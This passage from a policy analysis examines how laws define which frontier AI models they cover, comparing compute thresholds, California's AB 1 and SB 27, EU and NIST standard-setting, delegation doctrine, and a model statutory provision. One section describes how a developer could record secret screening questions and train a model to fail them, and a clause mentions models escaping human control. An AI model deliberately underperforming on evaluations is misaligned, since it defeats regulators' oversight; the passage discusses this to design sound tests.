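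CSIS concludes that the frameworks it compared generally leave room to update the compute threshold, but they do so in very different ways. The European Commission can change its figure by delegated act, while California's Department of Technology can only write to the legislature.

Having the same figure in three states makes compliance easier, since a developer can count its operations once. The figure is also harder to change, because the states have to coordinate. If only California lowered its threshold, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be a frontier model there but not in New York or Illinois. The three states could avoid this by referring to the same technical standard and agreeing to adopt new versions together, though each legislature would have to give up some control.

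The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This is a reasonable defence of flexible duties. But the 10^26 figure that determines which developers have those transparency duties is itself a prescriptive rule, so the argument also supports a coverage test that somebody can revise.

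### California's bills of December 2026

On 7 December 2026, before the first review was due, California legislators introduced two bills that would change whom state law covers. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would strengthen SB 53 and lower its threshold to 10^25 operations, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of both bills. SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would slow AI research at the largest companies.

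AB 1 would also change the test for the heavier duties. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) explains that the bill would define a large frontier developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. The heavier duties would then apply to the start-up with $5 billion from investors and no sales, which SB 53 leaves in the lighter tier.

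The lower compute threshold would raise the number of covered models from 3 to about 18, according to the Epoch AI count that CSIS cites. It would also match the EU threshold, so a developer could use the same figure in both places, although the EU and California count some operations differently.

A tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of efficiency gains at the sixfold yearly rate. Newsom signed SB 53 a little over 14 months before Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, so the new threshold would roughly restore the capability level that the old one represented at signing. If AB 1 took effect in January 2028, 27 months after the signing, efficiency would have improved about 56-fold (6^2.25), and the equivalent threshold would be about 1.8 × 10^24. AB 1 would still be an improvement, but its fixed threshold would soon need another cut.

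AB 1 would also place state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers and require risk assessments before a developer uses or releases a frontier model. Evaluators who work inside several companies would be well placed to notice when models below the 10^25 threshold start to match those above it. A provision could let their findings trigger a review of the threshold.

SB 27 delegates broad power to set companies' duties. Lifland and colleagues report that from July 2027 the Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of AI progress or require companies to use a minimum amount of compute for safety. Two other limits would start in April. One would cap the share of a company's compute that goes to frontier AI research, and the other would make the company wait before using a new frontier model for that research. The bill leaves both numbers blank for now, but it defines a frontier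 model as one trained with more than 10^25 operations.

Lifland and colleagues expect this figure to undermine the waiting period, because a company could continue its research using a new model below 10^25 while it waits. They recommend removing or revising the exemption. A capability test would be a natural revision, because the waiting period's purpose depends on how much a model can contribute to research.

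They also warn that SB 27 lets each developer choose how to count its operations. A company with several kinds of chip could choose the counting method and chip assignments that make its research share look smallest. Independent checks of the companies' reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. A standard for counting compute would help even if the legislature rejected capability tests.

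Some critics call any threshold that the leading companies support regulatory capture, in which those companies shape the rules to hold back their competitors. Mowshowitz expects this objection to both bills and replies that their main restrictions would fall on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The spending tests support this reply, since a company that spends $50 million a year on research would escape the heaviest duties. It could still have the lighter duties under AB 1 if it trained a model above 10^25, and cheaper chips will bring more such companies over that threshold. Periodic review would let the state exempt their models if the models proved ordinary.

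Both bills had just been introduced, so legislators may change the figures, as they did with SB 53. The California Department of Justice and Attorney General Rob Bonta are co-sponsors. Under the July 2025 version of SB 53, Bonta's office would have revised the definition.

### A federal definition

A federal law could override all of these state tests. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from the House of Representatives, has a coverage test that matches California's, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that for three years after enactment, the draft would override state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development, which could block parts of the new California bills. Nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December 2026.

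If Congress fixed the figure at 10^26 for those three years, efficiency gains at the sixfold rate would reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 216. If the federal law overrode state laws, states could not lower the threshold in the meantime, so the power to revise the figure would matter more in a federal law than in a state one.

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced AI models, develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier laws address. The federal body would consult the private sector and set up a process for updating the definition regularly. The proposal's main argument is that if each government revises its own definition, state and foreign definitions may become even more different from each other and stop matching the technology.

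The proposal assigns measurement to people who already test models and ties the definition to dangerous capabilities. Congress would have to decide whether the definition binds developers as soon as the body publishes it or only after a regulator adopts it, which test applies until the first version is ready, and what happens if the body misses a deadline. The proposal mentions consultation only with the private sector, so Congress should add independent researchers and the public, who bear the risk when a test misses a dangerous model.

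The definition would have to be public, unlike the classified benchmark in the June 2026 executive order. It could also influence state law without overriding it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to align its recommendations with a federal definition where that serves the law's purposes. It would therefore be harder for the department to recommend anything else if Congress adopted a fixed threshold of 10^26. The department could recommend a capability test without designing one if a federal regulation had already adopted it.

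## How standards bodies would specify the test, and what the law lets them decide

Researchers can assemble a benchmark in a few months. Before a law can rely on it, someone has to specify exactly how to run it, and a public authority has to accept the method. The first European AI standard took more than three years to reach that point, and a benchmark can stop being useful in less time.

### From a research method to a legal standard

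Suppose researchers publish a set of biology questions that separates dangerous models from harmless ones fairly well. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to turn it into a harmonised standard. A committee of experts from companies, universities, public bodies and consumer groups drafts the text. National standards bodies then collect comments and vote on the draft in a public enquiry, which usually lasts about three months. The committee revises the draft, and the national bodies normally vote again before publication.

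At that point the standard still has no special legal force. The European Commission checks that it accurately reflects the law and then cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, which creates the presumption of compliance. *Thinking Outside the Technical Standardisation Box* (Goodman, 2023) notes that the Commission often declines to cite a standard, usually on the advice of private consultants. European standards bodies normally review each published standard at least every five years.

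CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, set up a joint AI committee called JTC 21 in 2021. The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023. The first standard the committee finished was EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says covers the quality management systems of organisations that provide high-risk AI. Its public enquiry began in late 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October. Adoption came about 38 months after the request, and legal recognition took another three. A list of benchmarks updated every six months, as Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend, would have been revised six times in the same period.

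Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, describes heated debates among the hundreds of experts involved over working methods and participation rules. Smith also blames the complexity of the standards, the standards bodies' limited resources and the time it takes to reach consensus. A screening test should be quicker to write because it covers one kind of measurement, while JTC 21 had to cover everything from risk management to cybersecurity. But the test would help decide which companies the law regulates, so committee members would have more reason to fight over it.

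In October 2025 the standards bodies took emergency measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A standard could also skip the final vote if its public enquiry went well, and the committee would address any comments in the next version. Deferring comments on a screening test this way is reasonable if the next version arrives within a year, but not if it takes five years.

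The delays have already changed the law. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late standards as one reason complying with the AI Act had become a heavier burden than expected. According to Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, companies meanwhile work out their own definitions of compliance, which courts may later adopt because nothing else is available. If the missing standard were a coverage test, developers would decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so the statute needs a fallback figure.

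### Faster routes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, can publish guidance without a vote of outside members. It does not regulate AI companies. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates frontier models in partnership with their developers. On 30 January 2026 the center released a first draft of NIST AI 800-2, a guide to running automated benchmarks, and asked for comments within 60 days. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, states that following the guide is voluntary.

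Other governments used the draft quickly. By July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public AI institutes from nine countries and the EU, had completed its own guidance for outside evaluators. That guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), builds on NIST's.

In a pilot programme, NIST also writes "zero drafts" with public input and offers them as starting points for formal standards. One of the first two topics is AI testing and evaluation, and NIST invited comments on an outline in the summer of 2025. A committee that starts from a complete draft can spend its time on disagreements instead of writing the first version.

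The EU's Code of Practice took about nine months, from the autumn of 2024 to July 2025. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least*, calls it a bridge until harmonised standards exist. Christoph also describes AEF-1, an industry specification from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluators' independence, access to models and disclosure.

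| Route | Example | Time | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | EN 18286 | About 41 months, including legal recognition | Presumption of compliance |
| Code of practice | EU Code for general-purpose AI | About 9 months | Developers can use it to show compliance, but without the same presumption |
| Agency guidance | NIST AI 800-2 | 2 months of comment on the first draft | None, unless a law or contract refers to it |
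| Guidance from several governments | The international network's document | Published 6 months after the NIST draft it builds on | None, unless a law or contract refers to it |
| Industry specification | AEF-1 | As long as its writers need | None, unless a law or contract refers to it |

Formal standards are slow to change, so a regulator can limit the standard to the parts of the test that change little, such as how to draw questions from a pool, record answers and calculate a score. A public agency would keep the questions and model settings in a separate list, which it could update quickly when necessary. Driving tests work in a similar way, since examiners can replace the theory questions without changing the exam rules.

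### What a screening standard has to fix

Existing documents cover much of the method. Under the NIST draft, as summarized in Kristen Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (2026), evaluators should write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result, pick benchmarks that fit, report the uncertainty in each score, and guard against cheating, for example by thinking carefully before giving a model internet access. The international network adds detail on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. It describes automated tests as particularly valuable for screening, alongside periodic human review. But its guidance excludes interpreting results, so it doesn't advise on what score should count as high.

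In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) proposed a permanent EU body to write and update evaluation standards. They want evaluations to have four qualities. Internal validity means that the result is true under the test conditions and doesn't come from a flaw in the method. External validity means that the result also applies to the model's behaviour outside those conditions. An evaluation is reproducible if repeating it gives consistent results, and portable if different organisations can easily run it on their own equipment.

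The taskforce would belong to one of two bodies that the AI Act creates, the scientific panel or the advisory forum. It would update the standards about every twelve months, or sooner after an expert alert. It would also approve outside evaluators and audit their work. Paskov and colleagues would let the taskforce develop benchmarks but leave advice on classifying models to the scientific panel. In February 2026 Christoph was still urging the Commission to draw on the proposal.

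The next table gives an example of what a screening standard could contain. The figures are illustrative.

| Item | Example | Closest existing text |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 300 questions, drawn from a secret pool of 3,000 in fixed proportions by subject and difficulty | NIST draft and International Network, on choosing questions and preventing leaks |
| Access to the model | The finished model, plus a version that doesn't refuse dangerous questions | Paskov and colleagues, who also ask for the ability to fine-tune it |
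| Elicitation | Set tools and a set reasoning limit, with prompts tuned on separate questions | International Network |
| Scoring | Five attempts at each question, marked by a script | NIST draft and International Network |
| Cut-off | The score of a named reference model | Hobbhahn and colleagues' study for the Commission |
| Uncertainty | A rule for scores too close to the cut-off to call | NIST draft and International Network, on reporting uncertainty but not on what to do about it |
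| Who runs it | An approved evaluator, with a right for the regulator to repeat the test | AEF-1 |
| Retesting | After new tools, or further training above a set amount | No trigger in the network's guidance |
| Replacement | Every year, or once half of new models score above 90% | Paskov and colleagues, on yearly updates |

#### Secret questions

Keeping the questions secret is hard because the evaluator has to show them to the model. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer could record them. A developer that submits ten models a year, each tested on 300 random questions from the pool of 3,000, could record about 65% of the pool in that year (1 − 0.9^10). It could then train its next model to fail those questions, which would be an easy way to stay outside the law.

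The evaluator could run the model on isolated computers, perhaps at the developer's own offices so that the model can't leak either. Paskov and colleagues suggest such a secure research environment. A public body can also host the test. In July 2026 NIST launched a voluntary programme that tests AI models on hidden data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*. The first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public safety videos, so they wouldn't serve as a coverage test. NIST also warns that early scores may not predict performance on other tasks. But in running the programme, NIST is building much of the infrastructure a coverage test would need.

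#### Prompts and repeated attempts

An evaluator who tries many prompts and reports the best score on the same questions will overstate the model's ability. The international network therefore recommends tuning the prompts on one set of questions and testing on another, and suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning as a starting point. With only 300 questions, an 80% share would leave 60 for the test, and the standard error of a 60% score would rise from 2.8 to 6.3 percentage points. With a pool of 3,000, the evaluator can draw a few hundred for tuning and still have 300 for the test.

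The standard also has to specify how to count repeated attempts. A model with a 30% chance of answering each question correctly has an average score of 30%, but its chance of getting a question right at least once in five independent attempts is 83% (1 − 0.7^5). The average is more useful to a company that wants to rely on the model's first answer, while the higher figure better reflects the danger from an attacker who can keep trying and recognize the answer that works.

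Researchers at Princeton University tested 14 frontier models and found that a model often gets different results when it repeats a task under identical conditions. The university's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, while the draft mainly treats them as a trade-off between cost and precision. Running the $150 benchmark from the earlier example five times would cost $750, still a small fraction of the cost of a full evaluation.

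#### Scores near the cut-off

Suppose the cut-off is 60% and the test has 300 questions. A cautious rule would flag a model if the 95% range around its score reaches 60%, which takes a score of about 54%. A lenient rule would flag it only if the whole range is above 60%, which takes a score of about 65%. A model scoring in the 11-point gap between them would need a full evaluation only under the cautious rule. The choice of rule therefore determines how the law divides the risk of error between developers and the public, though an engineer might regard it as a statistical convention.

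A narrower range would make the choice matter less. NIST has also published a statistical method that, in many cases, measures the uncertainty in a model's score more precisely than current techniques do. It distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions they represent. A regulator that changes the questions every year needs to know accuracy on the wider set, because otherwise a developer could be covered or exempt merely because of which questions were chosen that year.

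#### Who runs the test, and when it wears out

A developer could run a screen itself at little cost, but it has a reason to want a low score. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) observes that claims about AI safety still rely on the companies' own evaluations or on evaluators they select. It proposes a body to accredit and fund independent evaluators. The standard should at least require complete records of the test, so that someone else can check them. The international network recommends keeping every question and answer, the exact model version and all the settings.

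Those records also help when a model performs worse on one company's servers than on another's, which can happen because of a faulty configuration or a compressed copy of the model. The network suggests comparing early results with published scores from the developer or others and investigating any large difference. A rule like this would probably have caught the misconfigured test of DeepSeek-R1 in the Commission's study.

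Most of the guidance is for people who want to learn about a model. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to address evaluations for certification, where the result has consequences for the developer. A legal coverage test would need similar additions, including deadlines, appeals and a statement of when a result expires.

Someone must also have a duty to replace the test. Just Security cites the 1978 American guidelines on whether hiring tests discriminate, which were written for paper-and-pencil tests. Neither Congress nor the responsible agency has produced an equivalent for AI hiring tools. The old guidelines remain in use although they don't fit the technology, and companies fill in the gaps themselves.

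NIST's newer work mostly concerns other kinds of evaluation. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) helps organisations design their own assessments, but a coverage test has to be the same for everyone. In November 2026 the center, by then abbreviated as CAISSI, requested comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift studies measure how much an AI system improves people's ability to do a task, so they would suit a full evaluation better than a low-cost screen.

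### What EU law lets a standards body decide

In the 1950s the High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, let private bodies run a scheme that spread the extra cost of imported scrap metal among steelmakers. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a demand for payment. In 1958 the Court of Justice ruled, in what lawyers call the Meroni doctrine, that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can review their use against objective criteria, but may not delegate wide discretion to make policy.

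Under that doctrine, a standards committee could describe how to ask 300 questions and calculate a score. Deciding how many harmless models should be covered to catch one additional dangerous model looks much more like policy. The Court relaxed the doctrine somewhat in 2014 by letting an EU financial agency restrict short selling. It did so because the legislation closely limited the agency's discretion and courts could review its decisions. That ruling supports delegating decisions to a public agency more than to a private committee.

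The EU treaties also require the legislature to decide the essential elements of a law itself, and allow it to give the Commission power to change only the non-essential ones. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission could therefore adopt a delegated act that names a particular version of a test and sets a cut-off. It would be much safer for the Commission to adopt each later version itself than for the delegated act to accept them all automatically, because automatic acceptance would let a private committee change which models the law covers.

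In James Elliott Construction (2016), the Court of Justice ruled that a harmonised standard is part of EU law, so the Court can interpret its text. The case involved a standard for building stone, and began when a Dublin builder sued its supplier after the stone beneath a youth centre swelled and cracked the building. One of the Court's reasons was the Commission's control over the standard-setting process, from the first request to citation in the Official Journal. If a developer and the Commission disagreed about what a harmonised evaluation standard meant by "reasonable effort", the question could end up before the Court, so a committee should write its instructions as carefully as a legislature would.

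If a standard is part of the law, people need to be able to read it. In Public.Resource.Org (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused, partly to protect the standards bodies' copyright. The Court ruled that the public interest in access outweighed the Commission's reasons for refusing, because people may need to read a standard to know what the law requires.

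A 2022 case about cigarettes shows how much a measurement method can matter. EU law limits the tar and nicotine in cigarette smoke and requires laboratories to measure them by international standards. Many filters have tiny holes that let in air and dilute the smoke. A smoker's fingers and lips cover some of the holes, but the laboratory machine leaves them open, so Dutch health groups argued that the method understated what smokers inhale. The Court upheld the law's reference to the standards, but ruled that they could not bind the general public unless the EU had published them in the Official Journal. The legislature had set the limits, but the people who wrote the method strongly influenced which cigarettes met them. A screening test that leaves out tools or limits a model's reasoning too tightly could understate danger in the same way.

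### What American law lets an agency or private body decide

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the Supreme Court lets Congress delegate decisions to an agency if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Courts have rarely found a statute too vague. In 2001 the Court upheld a law that told the Environmental Protection Agency to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". The Court also said that Congress must give more guidance when it delegates more power.

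The most recent major case is FCC v. Consumers' Research, which the Court decided 6–3 in June 2025. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telephone companies to subsidize phone and internet services, for example in rural areas and schools. The challengers argued that Congress should have capped how much the FCC could collect. The majority disagreed, because the statute describes whom the fund should help and which kinds of services it should pay for, and lets the FCC collect only what is sufficient for that purpose. By this reasoning, Congress could let an agency set a score for frontier models without putting a number in the statute, as long as the statute described the dangerous capabilities and the kind of developer it was meant to cover.

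The case also concerned delegation to a private company, which estimates how much money the fund will need. The FCC uses the estimate to set the charge. The Court accepted this because the company only advises and the FCC decides. In 1936, the Court had struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. A private standards committee could therefore propose a test, but the agency should be free to reject or change it. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could set a binding cut-off for their competitors, the arrangement would closely resemble the coal law.

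Three justices dissented in Consumers' Research and would have struck down the FCC's scheme. A legislature that expects the Court to become stricter has good reason to give more guidance than current doctrine requires. It should also expressly authorize the agency to define the covered models. Since the 2024 decision in Loper Bright, courts no longer defer to an agency merely because a statute is ambiguous, but they still respect a power that the statute clearly grants.

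#### Future versions of a standard

A legislature can usually copy an existing private standard into law, because its members can read the text before they vote. Adopting "the latest version" of a standard is more doubtful, since it gives the private body that writes it power over later changes. State courts decide this question under their own state constitutions and reach different answers. In 1919 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down a law that required electrical wiring to follow the National Electrical Code, written by a private association.

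California's courts have been more flexible. In 1968 the state's Supreme Court allowed an ordinance that would tie firefighters' pay in the city of Alhambra to pay in Los Angeles, even though Los Angeles could then change what Alhambra paid. The court reasoned that Los Angeles had its own incentive not to pay too much. An AI benchmark that companies use to choose products might have a similar safeguard, because its users want accurate scores. A test written only to decide which developers the state regulates would lack that safeguard, especially if those developers helped to write it.

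The rule for federal agencies is clearer. When a regulation refers to an outside standard, the reference covers only the edition that the Office of the Federal Register approved, and the agency has to act again to adopt a newer one. That takes time, but the agency can replace the test questions under the edition it has already adopted if the standard describes how to choose them and check their difficulty.

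### Company influence on the committees

Standards bodies rely on volunteers, and companies can afford to send more of them. If an expert whose time is worth $100 an hour had spent one day a week on EN 18286 for the 38 months from request to adoption, the work would have cost about $132,000. A large AI company could easily afford this, but a consumer group might have to give up its other work. Goodman adds that European standards bodies consist of industry representatives and do not answer to the public as legislators do. According to Just Security, companies also have a reason to keep standards loose.

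CEN and CENELEC reply that JTC 21 has attracted the widest participation in the history of European AI standards, including small companies, academics and campaign groups. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer organisation ANEC took part in EN 18286 from the beginning. ANEC's involvement shows that outsiders can contribute, but not how often they get their way. The emergency measures of 2025 also gave more responsibility to experts who were already active, which favours organisations that could afford to take part early. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, raised questions about the committee's transparency and the range of experts on it.

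NIST's process is easier to join because anyone can comment by email. The Princeton researchers did, and so did civil rights groups, in *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). But commenters don't get a vote, and NIST did not plan to publish the responses to AI 800-2, so readers of the final guide may not be able to tell which changes a company requested. A regulator that uses such guidance to decide coverage should publish the comments and its reasons for accepting or rejecting the main ones.

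Excluding companies would be a mistake, because their engineers know how models behave under different settings and how a developer might cheat. Public funding for independent experts would do more to balance the committee. Paying five experts for one day a week at the same rate would cost about $208,000 a year, less than half the price of one full evaluation in the earlier example.

### Policy choices inside a technical method

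Goodman's main objection is that standards bodies have to answer questions that are not technical. EU product law works well for toys and explosives, where a standard can specify measurable limits on physical danger. It works less well for fundamental rights, which require judgments that measurement can't settle, such as how much loss of privacy is acceptable to make training data more representative.

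A capability screen is closer to the toy than to the privacy question, because people who disagree about AI policy can still agree that a model answered 180 of 300 questions correctly. But they will disagree about what score should trigger closer scrutiny. A public authority should therefore adopt the cut-off, while experts write the test method. The authority can explain its choice to legislators and the public, and a court can check whether it followed the statute.

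The number of attempts and the rule for uncertain scores would normally be part of the method, but they affect which models the law covers as much as the cut-off does. The authority should therefore choose these too, after the experts have explained the options. It can also ask the experts to run each proposed version of the test on a set of existing models and publish the results. Most legislators would understand a list of the models each version covers better than a debate about standard errors.

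The same reasoning applies to the choice of authority. NIST's center has the expertise to write a method, but a March presentation (NIST, 2026) lists the center's areas of focus as supporting the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, tracking competition with China, and the security of American AI. These are legitimate aims for a government, but some could conflict with a low cut-off, so a regulator with a duty to protect the public would be a better choice to set it.

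The legislature can also delegate too much. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a 2022 bill, left the meaning of "high-impact" systems to later regulations. Critics objected that they couldn't judge a law whose rules did not exist yet, and the bill died in 2025. Publishing a draft test with a bill would answer much of this objection, because legislators could see which models the test would cover before they voted.

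### Paying to read the law

CEN-CENELEC's members sell EN 18286, *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), according to its catalogue entry. The price is unlikely to stop a frontier developer, but journalists, researchers and small companies also need to check what a standard requires. The Public.Resource.Org judgment gives them a strong claim to access in the EU. In the United States, a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that Public.Resource.Org could post private standards online once the government had made them part of the law.

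Standards bodies answer that sales fund their work and that they would produce fewer standards without the income. For a single screening test, a government can pay for the drafting and publish the text for free, as NIST does with its guidance. This would cost little compared with the cost of the evaluations that the test makes unnecessary.

A standard can publish the test method and keep the questions secret. It can describe the subjects, the range of difficulty and the scoring, and include a few retired questions as examples. Developers would still know what the test measures and what score they need to stay below. A developer that disputes its score could ask for a second test with new questions, and an independent expert could inspect the original ones in confidence.

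## Drafting the provision clause by clause

In American product safety law, Congress often specifies what a test must achieve and lets a private standards body write it. The most useful example for AI is the STURDY Act of December 2022, which deals with dressers that tip over onto small children. Congress listed the conditions the test had to meet, set deadlines, and provided for the case where no suitable standard appeared.

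### How a dresser test became law

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) approved its own rule on dressers in October 2022, after almost 200 child deaths since 2000. A furniture industry group asked a court to strike the rule down as too broad, according to Alabama Public Radio (2023). Congress then passed STURDY.

The act, codified in the U.S. Code as *Consumer product safety standard to protect against tip-over of clothing storage units*, requires a test that simulates the weight of a child of up to 60 pounds. The test must account for carpets, full drawers, several open drawers and moving forces, and be "objective, repeatable, reproducible, and measurable". If a standards body published a suitable standard within 60 days, the CPSC had to adopt it within 90 days of finding that it met the conditions. Otherwise, the CPSC had to write its own within a year.

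ASTM International, a private standards body, published a new dresser standard 39 days after the STURDY Act became law. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Clothing Storage Units* (2023) records a 3–1 vote in April to adopt it, and the rule took effect on 1 September, about eight months after the act. The first European AI standard took about 41 months. But CPSC staff had already worked on dressers with manufacturers, consumer groups and safety experts for more than five years, so the standard was nearly finished when STURDY set its deadlines.

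Commissioner Richard Trumka cast the vote against, and CPSC (2023) published his dissent the same day. In ASTM's test, an engineer places a 60-pound weight on the edge of an open drawer. CPSC staff had objected in 2022 that a climbing child leans out beyond the drawer and exerts much more force than a resting weight. The standard also never tests full drawers, a carpet and a climbing child together, although a bedroom can easily have all three. According to Trumka, staff estimated that under all three conditions the standard would protect 10% of typical 4-year-olds and no typical 6-year-olds.

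Three groups outside the industry, Parents Against Tip-overs, Consumer Reports and Kids in Danger, urged the CPSC to adopt the standard. The commission's chair expected it to reduce deaths and injuries significantly (Hoehn-Saric, 2023, *Statement of Chair Alexander Hoehn-Saric on the Commission’s Favorable Determination*). According to Product Safety Letter, the CPSC's own test needed precise measurements and might give different results for different samples of cheap particleboard furniture, while ASTM's pass-fail tests were simpler to apply.

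Congress had asked for a test that was both realistic and repeatable but had not said which mattered more, and the word "simulate" was vague enough that three commissioners could accept a test that staff had called unrealistic. A stricter act could have required the test to fail the dressers that had killed children. An AI law can similarly require a screening evaluation to flag models that full evaluations have already found dangerous.

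### The model provision

The ten clauses below are the author's illustration and don't come from any bill. Their figures are starting points for argument. "The regulator" means a public body with a duty to protect the public. A real bill would also need penalties, funding and rules on confidentiality.

#### Clause 1: covered capabilities

> A general-purpose AI model has covered capabilities if the model would make it substantially easier for someone to kill many people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, or if it could cause such harm itself by escaping human control. Tools and extra computation that a determined user could obtain count as part of the model.

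This definition is qualitative, and the later clauses supply the numbers. It guides the regulator when a number stops working. Without it, a regulator replacing a saturated benchmark would have to guess what the new one should measure, and a court might read the law as narrowly as the American court that exempted the early MP3 player. The wording resembles that of Executive Order 14110, which, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts, referred to models that help non-experts make weapons, enable powerful hacking or evade human control. The definition's second sentence covers abilities that a model gains from tools or from longer reasoning.

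#### Clause 2: the interim compute figure

> Until a screening evaluation is in force, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having covered capabilities unless the developer shows otherwise. This total includes the compute used for pretraining, all later training and generating training data. Once an evaluation is in force, a developer that plans to exceed 10^25 FLOP, or whose last model reached the cut-off, must notify the regulator and protect the new model from theft during training.

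This clause gives the law a working threshold until a usable test exists, as the default figure in Executive Order 14110 did. The EU already uses 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic (2026) recommends the same figure, combined with a revenue or spending threshold, and says a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. If the original law included the power to adopt one, the legislature would not need a second vote.

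Published estimates of training compute usually include only the final pretraining run, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds*. Without the sentence on counting, a developer could count only that run and leave out reinforcement learning.

#### Clause 3: adopting a screening evaluation

> The regulator may adopt a screening evaluation by naming one dated edition of a published standard, and must set the cut-off itself. Before doing so, it must publish a list of existing models that the test would flag and allow 60 days for comment. New questions written under the same edition take effect after 30 days unless the regulator objects. A developer that has spent more than $10 million on general-purpose AI in the past year, or has trained a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, must have each new model screened before release and again after any major change.

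The dated reference stops a private committee from changing who the law covers by publishing a new edition. The dresser rule, for example, names the edition that ASTM approved on 1 February 2023, and a later edition has no legal force until the CPSC accepts it.

Congress chose a different default for toys. Under the U.S. Code's *Mandatory toy safety standards*, ASTM's revisions become law 180 days after it notifies the CPSC, unless the CPSC finds within 90 days that they don't improve safety. Button batteries are treated similarly, and an older provision gives the CPSC only 30 days to object to changes in a standard for automatic garage doors. Automatic updates keep a rule current when an agency is slow, but they give more power to whoever writes the standard. The sample wording therefore applies the toy rule to questions, which quickly lose their usefulness, applies the dresser rule to the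 method, and lets only the regulator change the cut-off.

The comment period fills a gap in STURDY. The CPSC consulted manufacturers, consumer groups and safety experts while ASTM was finishing the dresser standard, but it skipped the usual formal public comment before issuing the rule. It considered that step unnecessary because the act required it to issue the rule once it had found that the standard met the conditions.

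Rescreening after major changes matters because later training can move a model across a cut-off. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

#### Clause 4: what the test must achieve

> The regulator may adopt an evaluation only if:
>
> (a) it flags every reference model that a full evaluation has found to have covered capabilities, and clears at least half of those found to lack them;
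>
> (b) an evaluator can run it for less than $20,000;
>
> (c) two evaluators using the same questions get scores within 3 percentage points of each other nine times out of ten;
>
> (d) developers cannot see or record the questions; and
>
> (e) someone independent of the developer can repeat the evaluation from its records.
>
> If these conditions conflict, (a) takes priority.

The list follows STURDY's but replaces the "simulate" requirement with a requirement that anyone can check the results. Condition (a) prevents the regulator from adopting a test that is cheap and repeatable but measures the wrong thing. Its second half excludes a test that flags nearly every model. The reference models would come from the interim period, when developers of models above 10^25 FLOP must commission full evaluations or show that their models are weaker than one already cleared. These will include few efficient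 models, so the regulator should evaluate some at its own expense and add them.

A drafter should ask a statistician whether each condition can be met. Suppose (c) let the two evaluators use different sets of 300 questions. Each score near 60% would have a standard error of 2.8 points, and the difference between them would have a standard error of 4. The two scores would agree within 3 points only about 55% of the time, so a good test would fail the condition. Using the same questions, with five attempts at each, removes most of that variation.

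#### Clause 5: presumption and rebuttal

> A model that reaches the cut-off counts as having covered capabilities unless the developer shows otherwise. The developer may do so with a full evaluation, or by showing that, on tests of every covered capability, the model scores lower than a model that a full evaluation has cleared. The regulator must decide within 60 days of receiving the evidence. If it does not, the developer may appeal as if the regulator had refused. The duties apply until the developer succeeds.

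The burden of proof falls on the developer, as in the EU, because the developer has the model and most of the evidence. The AI Act sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, so a developer with a good case could wait indefinitely. The appeal prevents that without exempting a dangerous model because an official was slow. A developer whose attempt based on forecasts failed could also try again with actual scores.

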